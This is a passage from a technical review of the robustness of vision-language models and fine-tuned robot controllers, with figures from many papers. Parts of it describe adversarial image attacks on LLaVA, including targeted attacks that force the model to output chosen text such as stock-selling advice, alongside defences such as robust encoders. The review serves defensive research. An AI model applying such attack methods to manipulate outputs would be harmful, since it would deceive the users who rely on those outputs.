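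The test is zero-shot for the defence, even though LLaVA-1.5 was trained on VQAv2 questions, because Schlarmann and colleagues never trained any part of LLaVA to caption attacked images or answer questions about them. The score under attack therefore measures how well the protection transfers to a task that was absent from adversarial fine-tuning.

### How CIDEr scores a caption

Captioning results usually come as CIDEr scores, which measure how much a model's caption has in common with several captions that people wrote for the same image. For each phrase length $n$ from one to four words, CIDEr turns a caption $c$ into a vector $g_n(c)$ with one entry per phrase. The entry is larger if the phrase occurs often in the caption and smaller if it occurs in the captions of many other images, so "giraffe" counts for much more than "a photo of". With $m$ human captions $s_1,\dots,s_m$, the score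 is roughly

$$\mathrm{CIDEr}(c)\approx\frac{1000}{4m}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(g_n(c),g_n(s_j)\big).$$

The usual version also penalises repetition and captions of the wrong length. The score is not a percentage, and a good model gets a little over 100 on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with five human captions per image. A score near zero means the caption shares almost no distinctive words with the human ones.

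### FARE and TeCoA in LLaVA-1.5

Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5 end to end, using gradients from the answer text back to the image pixels. They ran 100 steps of APGD with 16-bit arithmetic, which is fast but imprecise, and repeated this with several correct captions or answers, each time pushing the model away from one of them. They then set aside the images on which LLaVA already did badly and attacked the rest again with 32-bit arithmetic. For questions, they added attacks that steered the model towards particular wrong answers. The table shows results for 500 attacked images per dataset, with an attack size of 4/255. "TeCoA-4" and "FARE-4" are encoders tuned with attacks of the same size.

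| Vision encoder | COCO captions, clean (CIDEr) | COCO captions, attacked | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE-4 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

FARE-4 produces better captions than TeCoA-4 both with and without an attack. Each encoder keeps about 40% of its clean score under attack, so FARE-4's lead there comes from its better clean captions. On VQAv2, TeCoA-4 is 1.2 points ahead under attack, but with 500 images that is a difference of about six questions, which is too small to rank the two methods.

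The same experiment with OpenFlamingo helps show whether training on VQAv2 contributed to LLaVA's robustness. OpenFlamingo uses the same CLIP encoder with a different language model, and its developers did not tune it on VQAv2. Its clean score with the original encoder was only 48.5%. With FARE-4, it scored 46.1% on clean images and 21.0% under attack. It therefore kept 46% of its FARE-4 clean score, compared with 45% for LLaVA. Training on VQAv2 seems to have raised LLaVA's clean score without changing the share it keeps under attack.

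FARE-4 reduces performance on clean images more for some tasks than others. LLaVA lost about two points on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, but its accuracy on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, fell from 37.1% to 27.6%. Reading small lettering probably depends on fine detail that a robust encoder discards. An encoder tuned at 2/255 loses less performance on clean images but gives less protection, scoring 109.9 on clean COCO images and 31.0 under the 4/255 attack.

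Protection was much more complete against an attacker who wants LLaVA to write a specific sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six such texts on 25 images each, with 10,000 attack steps. The attacks succeeded all 150 times against the original encoder, even at 2/255, but never against FARE-4 or TeCoA-4 at either budget. Forcing an exact sentence is harder than causing any mistake, so a model can resist these attacks and still make mistakes under attacks that don't require a specific output.

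Images designed to fool ordinary LLaVA also had practically no effect on LLaVA when it used FARE-4. Its CIDEr score on them was 105.3, about the same as on clean images. An attacker who doesn't know about the substitution gains very little, and lowering the score to 40.9 requires attacking the protected model itself.

### Tuning on images from the test's own source

*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest substitution results. Its method, DAFT, adds captions to FARE's loss. For each attacked image, DAFT finds the most similar caption belonging to another image in the batch, and penalises the encoder unless the attacked image is closer to its own caption than to that one by a set margin. In LLaVA-1.5 at 4/255, DAFT beat FARE by an average of 2.1 CIDEr points on two captioning datasets and 0.9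 points of accuracy on four question-answering datasets.

They tuned every robust encoder in this comparison, including FARE, on COCO, which is also one of the captioning tests and the source of VQAv2's photographs. Comparing their FARE encoder with Schlarmann and colleagues' ImageNet-tuned one gives an idea of how much this overlap affects the scores. Both encoders were tuned at 4/255. The table shows LLaVA's clean score followed by its score under attack at 4/255.

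| Test | FARE tuned on ImageNet | FARE tuned on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 102.4 → 40.9 | 107.8 → 45.2 |
| VQAv2 | 68.3% → 30.5% | 67.6% → 33.0% |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 61.6 → 22.8 | 57.7 → 16.1 |
| TextVQA | 27.6% → 10.9% | 26.4% → 9.4% |

Encoders tuned on COCO score higher under attack on the two tests that use COCO photographs and lower on the two that don't. The two papers didn't use identical test images and attacks, but that can't easily explain the lower score on Flickr30k, where the original CLIP scored higher in Wang and colleagues' evaluation. COCO is much smaller than ImageNet, which may be why protection was weaker on other photographs. Captioning and question answering are still new tasks for these encoders, but testing them on COCO photographs doesn't measure transfer to a new kind of image.

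### Retraining the language model around a robust encoder

A robust encoder substituted for the original CLIP must stay close to it. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that this requirement limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead started with encoders that were already robust and repeated LLaVA's usual two-stage training with each one, using unaltered images and adapting the language model with LoRA.

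Their preferred encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, is the same size as LLaVA's usual one. Much like ΔCLIP, it was pretrained on attacked web images with captions. The table gives averages over two captioning and four question-answering datasets. The attack has multiple stages, like Schlarmann and colleagues', with a budget of 8/255, twice the budget FARE-4 was trained against.

| Encoder and training | Captions, clean (CIDEr) | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
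|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE-4 | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, robust training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with attacks in instruction tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Under attack, AdvXLCLIP-L scores 28 CIDEr points higher than FARE-4 on captioning and 11.7 accuracy points higher on question answering. It also loses less performance on clean images. The advantage is about the same at 4/255 with a single APGD attack, so it doesn't depend on the unusually large perturbation budget.

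These gains appear to combine the effects of retraining and a much better encoder. However, Malik and colleagues may also have retrained the language model for FARE-4, since they describe FARE as a plug-and-play baseline but list its scores among results from standard LLaVA training. If they did, the whole gain comes from the encoder. The small ViT-B/16 encoder, which learned its robustness from ImageNet alone, scored below FARE-4 even after LLaVA's full training, which suggests that retraining cannot make up for an unsuitable encoder.

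The average also includes one dataset with no gain. On VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people, FARE-4 scored 23.9% under the strong attack and AdvXLCLIP-L scored 23.0%. The correct response to many VizWiz questions is that the photograph doesn't provide an answer, and a model that can see very little may get those right. In Wang and colleagues' tests on clean images, LLaVA scored higher on VizWiz with TeCoA (42.5%) than with the original CLIP (38.8%), although TeCoA was worse on every other dataset. The lack of gain may therefore be weak evidence of a failure of transfer, even though VizWiz questions were not in LLaVA-1.5's tuning data.

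### Choosing an encoder before training

Training LLaVA around every candidate encoder would be expensive, so Malik and colleagues devised a cheaper test. They take a robust encoder $\phi_r$ and the original CLIP encoder $\phi_c$, freeze both, and train only a matrix $W$ that maps the robust encoder's vectors onto CLIP's:

$$\min_W\ \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big(1-\cos\big(\phi_c(x_i),\,W\phi_r(x_i)\big)\Big),$$

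where $B$ is the number of images in a batch. The mapped vectors $W\phi_r(x)$ can then stand in for CLIP's in ordinary zero-shot classification from category names. If they classify well under attack (PGD-10 at 1/255), the robust encoder evidently contains the kind of information that CLIP shares with language, in a form that a linear layer can extract. LLaVA's connecting layer has a similar job.

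Two large encoders, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, did well on this test. Both were pretrained on attacked web images with captions and then adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. Encoders trained for robustness on ImageNet alone did much worse. The ranking held in LLaVA, where AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G were far more robust than ViT-B/16.

That confirms the prediction for three encoders, one of which is far smaller than the other two. Malik and colleagues conclude that pretraining with both images and text matters more than scale, but they did not test an encoder with equally large robust pretraining on images alone. Their results better support a narrower conclusion, that fine-tuning on ImageNet removed information LLaVA needed, including much of what it needed to read text. AdvXLCLIP-H is AdvXL-H without that final fine-tuning. In LLaVA, it scored 57.2 on attacked COCO images, compared with 43.9 for AdvXL-H,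 and its accuracy on clean TextVQA images was twice as high (42.3% against 21.0%).

### Training the whole system on attacked images

Malik and colleagues also attacked the images during instruction tuning. For each training example, a three-step PGD attack altered the image to make the correct answer less likely. The optimiser then adjusted the connecting layer and language model to make that answer more likely, while the vision encoder stayed frozen.

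With the original CLIP encoder, this training lowered the average caption score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8 and question-answering accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%, while scores under the strong attack stayed at about zero. A likely reason is that an attack can move the output of a fragile encoder almost anywhere, so the vectors that reach the language model carry little reliable information about the image. Training the model to give correct answers from such vectors teaches it to rely on the question and ignore the image.

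With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised accuracy on attacked questions from 25.9% to 30.2% and caption scores from 41.6 to 43.5, but slightly reduced performance on clean images. Malik and colleagues call a robust encoder a strict prerequisite for this kind of training. Their experiment supports that claim for frozen encoders, but an original CLIP encoder might learn to resist attacks if it were trained with the rest of the model. When they unfroze AdvXLCLIP-L, however, its caption score under attack fell to 35.1, so instruction tuning can damage an encoder's existing robustness.

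This last step trains the model on attacked images paired with VQAv2 training questions, so its robust accuracy on VQAv2 is now a fine-tuned result. That accuracy rose by 5.2 points at 8/255. The paper's averages imply that accuracy rose by about as much, to roughly 28%, on VizWiz, whose questions were not part of this training.

### Does the question protect the answer?

Before robust encoders were used in LLaVA, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary multimodal language models can be surprisingly hard to fool when the prompt contains a specific question. In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, they altered images so that CLIP's encoder no longer matched them with text describing their content, such as "a photo of a sheep", and then showed the images to LLaVA-1.5. The attack used only the encoder, not the language model or the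 question. These are the results for PGD at 8/255.

| Task for LLaVA | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the image (share of captions matched to the right image) | 36.6% | 13.1% |
| Name the main object | 87.5% | 48.3% |
| Name the main object, with a sentence describing it in the prompt | 93.7% | 73.6% |
| Answer VQAv2 questions | 78.4% | 64.4% |
| Answer ScienceQA questions | 71.6% | 68.8% |

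Cui and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that the attack changes the encoder's information about the main object but leaves much of the rest intact. In an attacked photograph of an aeroplane, LLaVA could still tell whether it was sunset but got the plane's colour wrong. Across VQAv2, accuracy fell most on questions about what something was or what colour it had, and least on questions beginning with words like "is" or "can". That pattern fits their explanation, but accuracy on yes-or-no questions also has less room to fall, since guessing gets about half of them right.

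Cui and colleagues also suggest that text in the prompt helps the model recover what the image has lost. The strongest evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the added sentence described the correct object and so gave away much of the answer. With this hint, another model, BLIP-2, named the object correctly in 98.4% of images under a much stronger attack, slightly more often than on clean images. It was evidently answering from the text, as they suspect. Many ScienceQA questions can also be answered without the picture, and resisting attacks by ignoring the image isn't a useful kind of robustness.

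In practice the correct description is unknown, so Cui and colleagues also asked LLaVA a separate yes-or-no question about each of 20 possible objects. Each question included a description of the object, and they took the most confident "yes" as the answer. Accuracy on attacked COCO images rose from 48.3% to 65.3%. The method needs a fixed answer set and 20 queries per image, so it suits searching for particular objects better than open conversation.

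The question offers no such protection when the attacker takes it into account. Schlarmann and colleagues' attack on the complete LLaVA model reduced VQAv2 accuracy to zero with half of Cui and colleagues' pixel budget. Later work found that an attacker doesn't need to know the question. *QAVA* (2025) describes attacks that use randomly chosen questions and also lower accuracy on other questions, in InstructBLIP and several other models. *VEAttack* (2025) attacks only the encoder, as Cui and colleagues did, but doesn't target a particular object. In most of its examples, LLaVA-1.5 gives wrong answers. In one exception, the attack left intact the content that the question was about.

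Malik and colleagues also tried prompts that warned LLaVA of a possible attack, which earlier researchers had found useful against a single APGD attack. Against the multi-stage attack, the warnings barely helped LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder, though they added a little protection when the encoder was already robust. Adding random noise to the image worked far better and brought LLaVA with the original encoder close to the robust models. The attack took the noise into account, but Malik and colleagues say the result does not extend to an attacker with full knowledge of the defence.

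There is little direct evidence on whether newer models behave as Cui and colleagues described. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) describes attacks on question answering as less successful than attacks on image classification, even when the attacker has the model's weights, but it tests LLaVA-1.5 and PrismVLM, both older designs. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) attacks the encoder of the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 200 images, but it examines which images are easy to attack, not how the question affects the attack. In that study, a measure of the main object's texture, which predicts vulnerability in some older classifiers, had almost no correlation with the attack's loss. The texture of the whole image was a better predictor. To settle whether the question matters, someone would have to give a recent model the same attacked images with different questions, some about the attacked object and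 some not, and no such experiment seems to have been published.

### Images that mislead without an attacker

Robust encoders can also make a model worse at images that are difficult for ordinary reasons. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, the April 2026 audit of 22 models, included four FARE and two TeCoA encoders. It tested them on ImageNet-A, on photographs of objects with a misleading written label attached, and on generated pictures of animals in odd situations, such as green dogs in clothes on a foggy day. (An algorithm had searched for descriptions whose pictures would fool a classifier, so this last set is natural only in the sense that nobody altered individual pixels.)

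In classification, robust CLIP scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on the mislabelled objects, both lower than standard CLIP's scores. The audit reaches the same general conclusion for segmentation (marking the part of an image that shows a given object) and question answering, but it gives exact figures for robust CLIP only in classification. Maps of the image regions that influenced the result suggest that robust training spread the encoder's attention more evenly but did not stop written labels from misleading it.

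The question-answering part of the audit is only indirect evidence about models like LLaVA, because it tested all the CLIP encoders in CLIP-ViL, an older visual question-answering system with no large language model. Tests of complete models on POPE, a set of questions about whether a particular object is in an unaltered photograph, are more direct evidence. In Schlarmann and colleagues' test, LLaVA-1.5 had an average F1 score of 84.5 with the original CLIP, 76.3 with FARE-4 and 72.2 with TeCoA-4, so the robust encoders made LLaVA more prone to errors about what was pictured. Malik and colleagues' retrained models avoided most of this loss. AdvXLCLIP-L scored 83.4, and 84.8 after instruction tuning with attacks, compared with 86.4 for the original CLIP and 77.1 for FARE-4 in the same test.

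## What do tests of task-fine-tuned systems show?

Models fine-tuned for one task often handle input changes that leave the correct response the same, but often fail when a change calls for a different response. In a 2026 test, a robot controller succeeded 96% of the time both on the tasks it had trained on and with reworded instructions, but 27% of the time when objects had swapped places. Fine-tuning on one task can also lower a model's scores on other tasks by 20 points or more, though some of that loss is reversible.

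### What only a fine-tuned test can measure

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so testing the released model can't show how the tuned one will behave on its specialised task. Some tasks have no useful zero-shot score. For example, a multimodal language model needs training on demonstrations before it can turn camera images into movements of a particular robot arm.

However, if a test of a fine-tuned system allows only the training labels as answers, it cannot measure whether the system can handle anything outside that list. Suppose a developer trains a classifier with one output for each of the 37 breeds in Oxford-IIIT Pets. Tests on the dataset's own photographs can measure whether blur makes the classifier confuse a beagle with a boxer, but they would not reveal that it names one of the 37 breeds when given a photograph of a wolf. With zero-shot CLIP, a tester could add "wolf" to the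 list of answers.

### Small added modules and full fine-tuning

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2023) carried out an early systematic study of fine-tuned image-text models, *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*. Their main model was CLIP-BART, which passes image features from CLIP to a small language model. They adapted it in 11 ways to four datasets: VQAv2 and GQA (question answering), COCO (captioning) and NLVR2, in which the model judges whether a statement about two photographs is true. They then tested it with 96 image corruptions, such as snow and blur, and 87 text corruptions, such as typos and dropped words, counting each level of severity separately.

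Most of the 11 methods train only small added modules. An adapter, for example, takes a layer's vector $x$, shrinks it with a matrix $D$, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, expands the result with a matrix $U$ and adds it back:

$$h=x+U\,\sigma(Dx).$$

Chen, Gu and colleagues measured relative robustness, the share of the clean score $P_I$ that remains as the corrupted score $P_O$:

$$\mathrm{RR}=1-\frac{P_I-P_O}{P_I}=\frac{P_O}{P_I}.$$

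The table gives clean accuracy and relative robustness at the highest severity.

| Method | Weights trained | VQAv2, clean | RR, images | RR, text | GQA, clean | RR, images | RR, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 66.8% | 84.9% | 73.7% | 55.0% | 89.2% | 66.9% |
| Adapter shared by all tasks | 4.2% | 65.4% | 85.8% | 77.6% | 54.1% | 82.5% | 67.5% |
| Half-shared adapters | 8.4% | 65.2% | 85.2% | 76.8% | 53.0% | 89.4% | 68.2% |
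| LoRA shared by all tasks | 5.9% | 65.3% | 84.8% | 74.5% | 53.2% | 82.6% | 63.9% |

They conclude that adapters can be more robust than full fine-tuning at a similar clean accuracy. The advantage is very small for images. On corrupted VQAv2 images, the fully tuned model still answered slightly more questions correctly, with 56.6% accuracy compared with 56.0% for the shared adapter (clean accuracy multiplied by relative robustness). With corrupted questions, the shared adapter leads by 50.7% to 49.2%.

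Relative robustness tended to fall as the training data increased from 20% to 100% of each dataset. As with effective robustness, a lower figure doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes. If clean accuracy rises from 60% to 66% and corrupted accuracy from 52% to 56%, relative robustness falls from 87% to 85% even though the model has improved on both. Training more parameters didn't reliably help either.

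Text corruptions did more damage than image corruptions on all three datasets that include a question or statement, partly because the models could often answer without the image. When Chen, Gu and colleagues replaced every image with a blank one, most of the adapted models kept more than half of their score on these datasets. This is expected on NLVR2, where guessing gets half the answers right, which is 68% of the fully tuned model's score. The study compares ways of fine-tuning and has no score for CLIP-BART before adaptation, so it can't show whether fine-tuning itself made the model more or less robust.

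### Robot controllers in changed scenes

Much of the recent work on the robustness of fine-tuned models concerns robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Developers commonly fine-tune these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The usual test covers four suites of ten tasks each. Each task has up to 50 demonstrations for training and 50 trials for testing.

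The test tasks match the training tasks except for slight differences in where objects start. Scores are now close to the maximum. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists several models at 97% to 98.6%, including some with no earlier training on robot data.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied seven kinds of change to these tasks and tested ten fine-tuned models without retraining them. The table gives success rates for three of the models and for a version of OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera.

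| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 66.4% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% | 24.8% |
| Reworded instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 63.3% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 73.0% |
| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 67.7% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% | 75.8% |
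| Object layout | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 70.3% |

Changes to the camera position and the robot's starting pose hurt performance the most overall. The wrist camera helps with changes to the camera position because the test moves only the external camera.

Fei and colleagues used this work to build LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of 10,030 changed tasks, on which OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6% overall. Two newer models scored higher. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% on the original tasks and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus for a model fine-tuned only on the official demonstrations. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model built on Qwen3.5-4B scored 96.8% on the original tasks and 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus.

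*RoboSeed* calls its LIBERO-Plus result "zero-shot" because the model had no extra training for the changed scenes. *Libra-VLA* (2026) uses the term the same way and separately reports 82.3% after training on LIBERO-Plus's own training set. All of these models had trained on demonstrations of the underlying tasks, so both kinds of score come from fine-tuned models. Only the scores without LIBERO-Plus training measure how well a model handles changes it wasn't trained for.

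### How far can a lookup table go?

High scores on these benchmarks don't require a trained controller. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, stored the observations from LIBERO's demonstrations together with the movements that followed them. At each moment of a test, their program finds the $k$ stored observations closest to the current one and averages their movements $a_i$, giving more weight to those at a smaller distance $d_i$:

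$$a=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i a_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{-d_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{-d_j/\tau}}.$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The program computes distances from a standard ImageNet classifier's image features, CLIP's text features for the instruction, and measurements such as the robot's pose. It scored 91.7% on LIBERO and 82.4% on 420 changed tasks from LIBERO-Plus. On the changed tasks, it beat seven of the nine public robot models in the comparison, and its 9.3-point drop between the two benchmarks was the smallest.

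So a model can do well on LIBERO-Plus by repeating demonstrated movements, as long as it recognises which ones apply. That ability is useful, but it is less than the general skill one might infer from a score of 80%. Instructions do matter, since the lookup program scored 27 points lower on LIBERO when it ignored them.

Fine-tuned results reported under one model name can also vary widely. π0 scored 94.2% on the original tasks in Fei and colleagues' tests but 71.9% in Grachev and colleagues', probably because the two groups used different fine-tuned versions.

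### Three explanations for a fall in score

A tuned model may do badly on a changed test because it has lost an ability it had before tuning. It may instead rely on features peculiar to the training set, such as a fixed camera angle. Or the training examples may fit more than one rule, and the changed test may require a different action under each. If the soup is on the left in every demonstration of "pick up the soup", the data fit "pick up whatever is on the left" equally well, and a controller that learns the wrong rule makes no errors on its training data.

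These explanations need different checks. Testers need a score from before the tuning to establish forgetting. If a system relies on peculiar features, it should fail when testers vary something irrelevant, and improve when developers vary it in training. If the training data leave a choice open, more examples of the same kind won't help, but examples that settle the choice should.

Much of the failure with changed camera positions seems to come from reliance on features peculiar to the training data. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations in varied scenes. Its success rate with changed cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and its overall LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The added variety helped much less with changed starting poses, where success rose from 21.7% to 30.3%.

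Grachev and colleagues provide some evidence on forgetting from a simpler version of their lookup, which used the robot models' own image features from before and after LIBERO fine-tuning. Tuning had changed the vision-language part of eight models, and for seven of them the tuned features scored 5 to 37 points higher on LIBERO-Plus. Damage to image features is therefore unlikely to explain those seven models' failures. With π0-FAST's tuned features, the lookup succeeded on 74.0% of the changed tasks, while the complete model succeeded on only 25.7%, so the part that produces movements evidently wasn't using all the information available to it. The exception was π0, whose lookup score fell from 56.7% to 2.4% after tuning. The program searched only demonstrations of the correct task, so this experiment can't detect a loss of language ability.

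### When the right movement changes

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also changed LIBERO's objects, positions, instructions and surroundings, and in some tests the task itself. OpenVLA and π0, which score above 90% on the original tasks, fell to 0% when the experimenters moved the objects. π0.5, a newer version of π0, still scored 38% on one suite. When the experimenters removed the target object, a model still reached for the place where it usually was, and replacing the instruction with "xxx" hardly affected the movement. Zhou and colleagues attribute the high LIBERO scores largely to rote memorisation.

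*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a reply to LIBERO-PRO, reports that the benchmark's released code gave the model the old instruction but scored it on the new task. As a result, a model that followed its instruction would fail. The reworded instructions never reached the model either, so stable scores on that test didn't measure how the model handles language. LIBERO-PRO's maintainers have acknowledged the fault, which doesn't affect the tests with moved objects.

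Chen, Hou and colleagues corrected the code and tested π0.5 and Nvidia's robot model GR00T-N1.7. The table shows their results averaged over the four suites.

| Change | Does the required movement change? | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 96% | 93% |
| Reworded instruction | No | 96% | 92% |
| New appearance of objects | Usually not | 87% | 77% |
| Objects swap positions | Yes | 27% | 1% |
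| New task | Yes | 26% | 20% |

The new tasks were feasible. In one suite, a scripted program that knew the objects' exact positions completed 90 of 100 trials, while π0.5 succeeded in 11%.

Chen, Hou and colleagues also watched what π0.5 did in 381 trials with changed scenes or instructions. In 69% it performed a behaviour from training, usually the original task but sometimes a different one. In 27% it did or nearly did what was required, and 4% ended without any coherent movement. A new instruction often triggered the wrong demonstrated task, so language did affect the model's behaviour. When the experimenters put another object in the target's usual place and then shifted it by 10 centimetres, π0.5 followed the wrong object to its new position in all nine trials, which means it wasn't replaying fixed movements.

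Their explanation is that the training data left the choice open. A controller trained to minimise squared error learns the average demonstrated movement $a$ for a scene $s$ and instruction $\ell$. If all demonstrations of an instruction follow nearly the same path, then across the training data

$$\mathbb{E}[a\mid s,\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}[a\mid \ell],$$

and a controller can fit them by choosing a path from the instruction alone, using the camera only for small corrections. Chen, Hou and colleagues derive a version of this for flow matching, the training method of both models.

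Even when they raised the share of original demonstrations used in training from 25% to 100%, success with swapped objects or new tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the original tasks. They then added demonstrations in mirrored or shifted scenes, where the same instruction requires a different movement, and trained on each original demonstration together with its altered counterpart. In a version of π0.5 with a frozen language model, average success rose from 36% to 59% with swapped objects, but only from 21% to 28% on new tasks.

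An experiment on a physical robot arm is clearer evidence because it kept the number of demonstrations fixed at 400. The robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in unseen positions when all the demonstrations used one layout, and in 30 when they were spread over four layouts. Paired training raised this to 35.

The added data helped only with the choices it covered. In one LIBERO suite, every instruction was about a bowl, and the retrained model still picked up the bowl when asked for a different object. The added scenes also have to look different enough from the originals for the model to tell them apart. In an early attempt, using scenes mirrored front to back reduced success on one suite's original tasks from 94% to 24%, apparently because the mirrored images resembled the originals but required different movements.

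### What models lose on other tasks

In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting directly. They tuned three multimodal language models on five tasks in sequence: identifying birds, counting, answering medical questions, reading text and telling the time. Before and after tuning, they tested each model on eight other benchmarks, including questions about charts, documents and science. The table gives, in percentage points, the average gain on each task just after training on it and the change on the eight other benchmarks at the end of the sequence.

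| Weights trained | LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +29.9 / −27.4 | +31.7 / −32.0 | +17.3 / −17.5 |
| Language model | +31.8 / −23.3 | +36.2 / −35.9 | +16.8 / −24.6 |
| Attention layers only | +24.9 / −0.6 | +28.3 / −7.7 | +16.1 / +0.6 |
| Part of the feed-forward layers | +30.5 / −2.1 | +28.0 / −8.7 | +16.8 / −4.6 |

LLaVA-OneVision scored 76.4% on the other benchmarks before tuning, and full fine-tuning reduced that score by more than a third. This is close to the before-and-after test needed to show how tuning affects a complete model under distribution shift, but the benchmarks change the task as well as the kind of image.

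Some of the lost ability came back when Zhu and colleagues tuned the model on a different task, which wouldn't happen if the first round had erased it. They suspected that the model was carrying over the answer format of its latest task. To check, they tuned LLaVA-OneVision on counting, had it write captions $\hat y$ for a set of images $\mathcal{B}$, and measured how likely it was to produce a number at each position $j$:

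$$\mathrm{NTB}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{I\in\mathcal{B}}\frac{1}{|\hat y_I|}\sum_{j}\ \max_{v\in C}\ p\big(v\mid \hat y_{I,<j},\,I\big).$$

Here $C$ is the set of digits and number words. This number bias had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the loss on other benchmarks. After training on counting, one version captioned a picture with "There are 2 photos in the photo". It could still recognise objects, so in this case much of the apparent forgetting was a change in how the model answered. The probe covers only counting, and the other tasks may cause different kinds of loss.

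The probe also suggests why training only the attention layers does so little harm. Such training barely changed the number bias. According to Zhu and colleagues, these layers mainly select and combine information from the input, while the feed-forward layers have more influence on which words the model produces.

Zhu and colleagues also tested established methods for reducing forgetting. A penalty for departing from the earlier model's word probabilities reduced forgetting but could limit learning. Models trained with LoRA often learned less. WiSE-FT, which averages the old and new weights, preserved performance on other tasks better than the penalty did but needed a mixing coefficient suited to each task. *Model-Dowser* (2026) reports that researchers usually test such methods on multimodal models while tuning only the last layers of the language model. It finds that the methods become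 weak and unstable when tuning includes earlier layers.

The choice of training examples also affects how much a model forgets. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model generates its own answers and learns from feedback on them, instead of copying supplied answers as in ordinary fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept its performance on earlier tasks much better with this method. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) found that learning was slower with reinforcement fine-tuning, but that ordinary fine-tuning on answers generated this way also reduced forgetting. Training on answers to which the model already assigns a high probability changes its output less, which fits Zhu and colleagues' explanation.

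A model can pass a check for forgetting after one round of tuning and fail after later rounds. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to tune Janus-Pro-7B, a model that both answers questions about images and generates them. After one round, they found no loss on four public benchmarks or in ordinary English text. After three consecutive rounds, the model had lost the ability it learned one round earlier. Its perplexity on general text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, was also ten to a hundred times or more that of the original model.

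## How do scoring choices change the verdict?

The same predictions can make a zero-shot model look either more or less robust than its fine-tuned version, depending on how researchers score them. Choices such as which answers to allow can change a score by several points, often more than the difference between the models.

### One pair of models under five measures

Wortsman and colleagues list scores for CLIP before and after training a linear classifier on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

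| Measure | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIP with a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 76.2% | 85.4% |
| Average accuracy on five shifted datasets | 73.3% | 71.8% |
| Drop from ImageNet to the shifted datasets | 2.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Share of ImageNet accuracy retained | 96% | 84% |
| Average of ImageNet and shifted accuracy | 74.8% | 78.6% |

Shifted accuracy shows which model makes fewer mistakes on the new images, and here the zero-shot model leads by just 1.5 points. The drop, $A_{\mathrm{ref}}-A_{\mathrm{shift}}$, shows how far a user's expectations would be off if they relied on the ImageNet score. The share retained, $A_{\mathrm{shift}}/A_{\mathrm{ref}}$, expresses the same loss in proportion to where the model started. (Effective robustness instead compares a model with ImageNet-trained models of equal ImageNet accuracy.)

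The linear classifier looks much less robust than the zero-shot model when scored by the drop in accuracy or the share of accuracy retained, but mostly because it improved on ImageNet. Its drop is 10.7 points larger, and 9.2 of those points are its gain on ImageNet. A model that guessed at random would have no drop, so neither measure is very informative without the underlying accuracies.

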